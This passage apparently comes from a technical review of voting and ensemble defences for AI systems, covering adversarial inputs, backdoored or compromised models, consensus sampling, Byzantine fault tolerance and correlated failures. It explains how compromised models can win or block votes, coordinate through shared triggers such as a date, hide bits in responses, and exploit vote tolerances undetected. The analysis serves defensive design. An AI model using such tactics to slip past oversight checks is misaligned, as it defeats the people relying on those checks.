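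Removing this similarity would help less than you might expect. Suppose fooling each of three models takes an alteration of size 1 in a particular direction, and the three directions are at right angles, so an attack on one model has no effect on the others. An attacker can defeat a two-of-three vote by adding two of these alterations together. By Pythagoras, the combined alteration has size √2, or about 1.4. If the voter requires all three models to agree, the attacker must fool all three, but the size rises only to √3, or about 1.7. Real models don't respond so simply, but the calculation shows why models with unrelated weaknesses can still share an adversarial input.

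Several groups have trained models to have different weaknesses. Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, rewarded networks for distributing probability differently among the wrong labels. This lets the networks differ without becoming less sure of the right label, and the combined network resisted attacks better in their tests. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then tried stronger attacks on 13 published defences, including this one, and got around all of them. Yang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, improved resistance to altered inputs made to fool other models. An attacker with access to the versions can instead search directly for an input that fools most of them. A developer therefore has to test the whole system, including the voter, against an attacker who knows how it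 works.

Voting can guarantee protection against some adversarial inputs if each vote depends on only a small part of the input. Levine and Feizi developed a method that classifies a picture repeatedly, each time with a different small set of pixels visible. A few altered pixels can then affect only a few votes. On ImageNet, this guaranteed the median picture's label against changes to 16 pixels, compared with one pixel for an earlier method. It gives no protection against a faint change to every pixel, since that would affect every vote.

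Language models have a similar weakness. Kalai and colleagues note that some "universal" jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, work on models from different developers. They therefore expect consensus sampling to be more useful against backdoors than against jailbreaks.

### Compromised models

A compromised version can give any output, including the most harmful one at the worst moment. The number of compromised versions a vote can tolerate depends on the quorum. If N versions vote and the quorum is m, it takes m compromised versions to win the vote on their own and N − m + 1 to prevent the remaining versions from reaching the quorum.

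| Quorum among five versions | Compromised versions needed to win | Compromised versions needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

These counts assume that the honest versions are always right. Suppose two of five versions are compromised and always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, while the other three are honest, independent and 90% accurate. The majority is wrong whenever any honest version is wrong, which happens on 27% of inputs. With five such honest versions, it would be wrong on only 0.9%.

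Consensus sampling, which accepts an output according to the probabilities that several models assign to it, can tolerate more compromised models. With k models and a setting of s, its bound on risk holds as long as at least s models are safe. To escape the bound, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models. With five models and s = 2, three can be compromised, but those three can assign zero probability to every harmless output and force the system to abstain every time. Limiting abstentions as well requires a majority of safe models whose output distributions overlap, so only two of the five can be compromised.

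Shared pretraining can reduce these numbers to zero. Suppose a developer makes three of five versions from one pretrained model and the other two from separate ones. An attacker who plants a backdoor in the shared model controls a majority with a single compromise if the backdoor survives fine-tuning. The developer should therefore count the separate compromises an attack needs, including those of shared data and software, instead of counting versions. Ghitu and Wicker's 500 models all start from the same pretrained model, so their guarantee covers only poisoned fine-tuning data.

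### Byzantine fault tolerance

Computer networks have long had to cope with machines that fail in arbitrary ways, such as by sending different answers to different recipients. Engineers call these failures Byzantine. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes applying the protections developed for networks to AI systems. Several AI models would handle each important decision, and the system would act only once enough of them agreed. The paper includes no experiments.

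To tolerate f faulty models, the scheme needs 3f + 1 models and a quorum of 2f + 1. For one faulty model, it needs four models and a quorum of three. Any two groups of three among four models share at least two members, and at least one of those is non-faulty. A non-faulty model supports only one output, so two different outputs can't both reach the quorum, even if the faulty model supports both.

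A majority vote needs only 2f + 1 models, because it relies on a trusted voter that receives one output from each. The additional models allow the system to do without that voter, which removes a single point of failure, but they don't make the agreed answer more likely to be right. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that models that are all biased in the same way may consistently agree on a bad decision.

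Classical Byzantine fault-tolerant systems run copies that should produce identical results from the same input, but sound AI models can legitimately disagree. deVadoss and Artzt suggest mapping each output to one of a small set of actions, or having one model propose an output that the others check. The second method avoids false alarms over harmless differences, but a compromised proposer can choose the most harmful output that the others will accept.

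The guarantee also requires that at most f models are faulty. It holds even if those f coordinate, but deVadoss and Artzt state that it is void if a common cause makes more than f models faulty. They recommend using models with different designs, training data and suppliers. But models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes, as the results on exam questions showed, and compromised models can coordinate without exchanging messages, for example if the same date triggers them all.

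*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the protection from combining AI safety techniques depends on whether they fail independently. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and an accident requires all ten to fail, the chance of an accident is one in ten billion when they fail independently and one in ten when they always fail together. Even a 1% chance of a common cause that disables all ten would raise the chance of an accident from one in ten billion to about one in a hundred. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques and tentatively concluded that they share many of the conditions under which they might fail.

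The Byzantine scheme could still protect against a hardware fault or break-in that affects only one model. A developer who wants to claim more has to give evidence that no single cause can affect more than f models.

### How a looser vote helps an attacker

Designers loosen a vote so that harmless differences don't cause abstentions, but an attacker can use the same tolerance to shift the result undetected. Suppose two versions estimate the distance to the car ahead, and the system returns their average if they differ by no more than 2 metres. A compromised version can always report 2 metres more than the honest one, which makes the average 1 metre too high without triggering an alarm. If the car should brake at 30 metres and the true gap is 29.5, the average is 30.5 and the car doesn't brake. With a tolerance of 0.5 metres, the attacker could add only 0.25 metres. With three versions, returning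 the median is safer, as it is for accidental errors.

Averaging models' scores creates a similar weakness, because it gives confident models more weight and a compromised model can always report high confidence. If two uncompromised versions give the right answer probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 and the compromised one gives it 0, the average is 0.43, so on a yes-or-no question the system picks the wrong answer. A majority vote would return the right one. deVadoss and Artzt suggest weighting votes by each model's own estimate of its uncertainty, which would expose their scheme to this attack.

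Increasing the number of rounds in consensus sampling from three to ten reduces abstentions, but it more than triples the bound on risk and lets a response carry about 3.5 bits of hidden information instead of 2.

Lowering the quorum is most dangerous when the honest versions disagree legitimately. Suppose three honest versions describe the object ahead as a van, a lorry and a delivery vehicle, while two compromised versions report a clear road. If the voter compares the words and returns the most common answer, the clear road wins with two votes, because each of the other answers has only one. With a quorum of three, the voter would abstain. If it first grouped the three descriptions as "vehicle", that answer would win by three votes to two.
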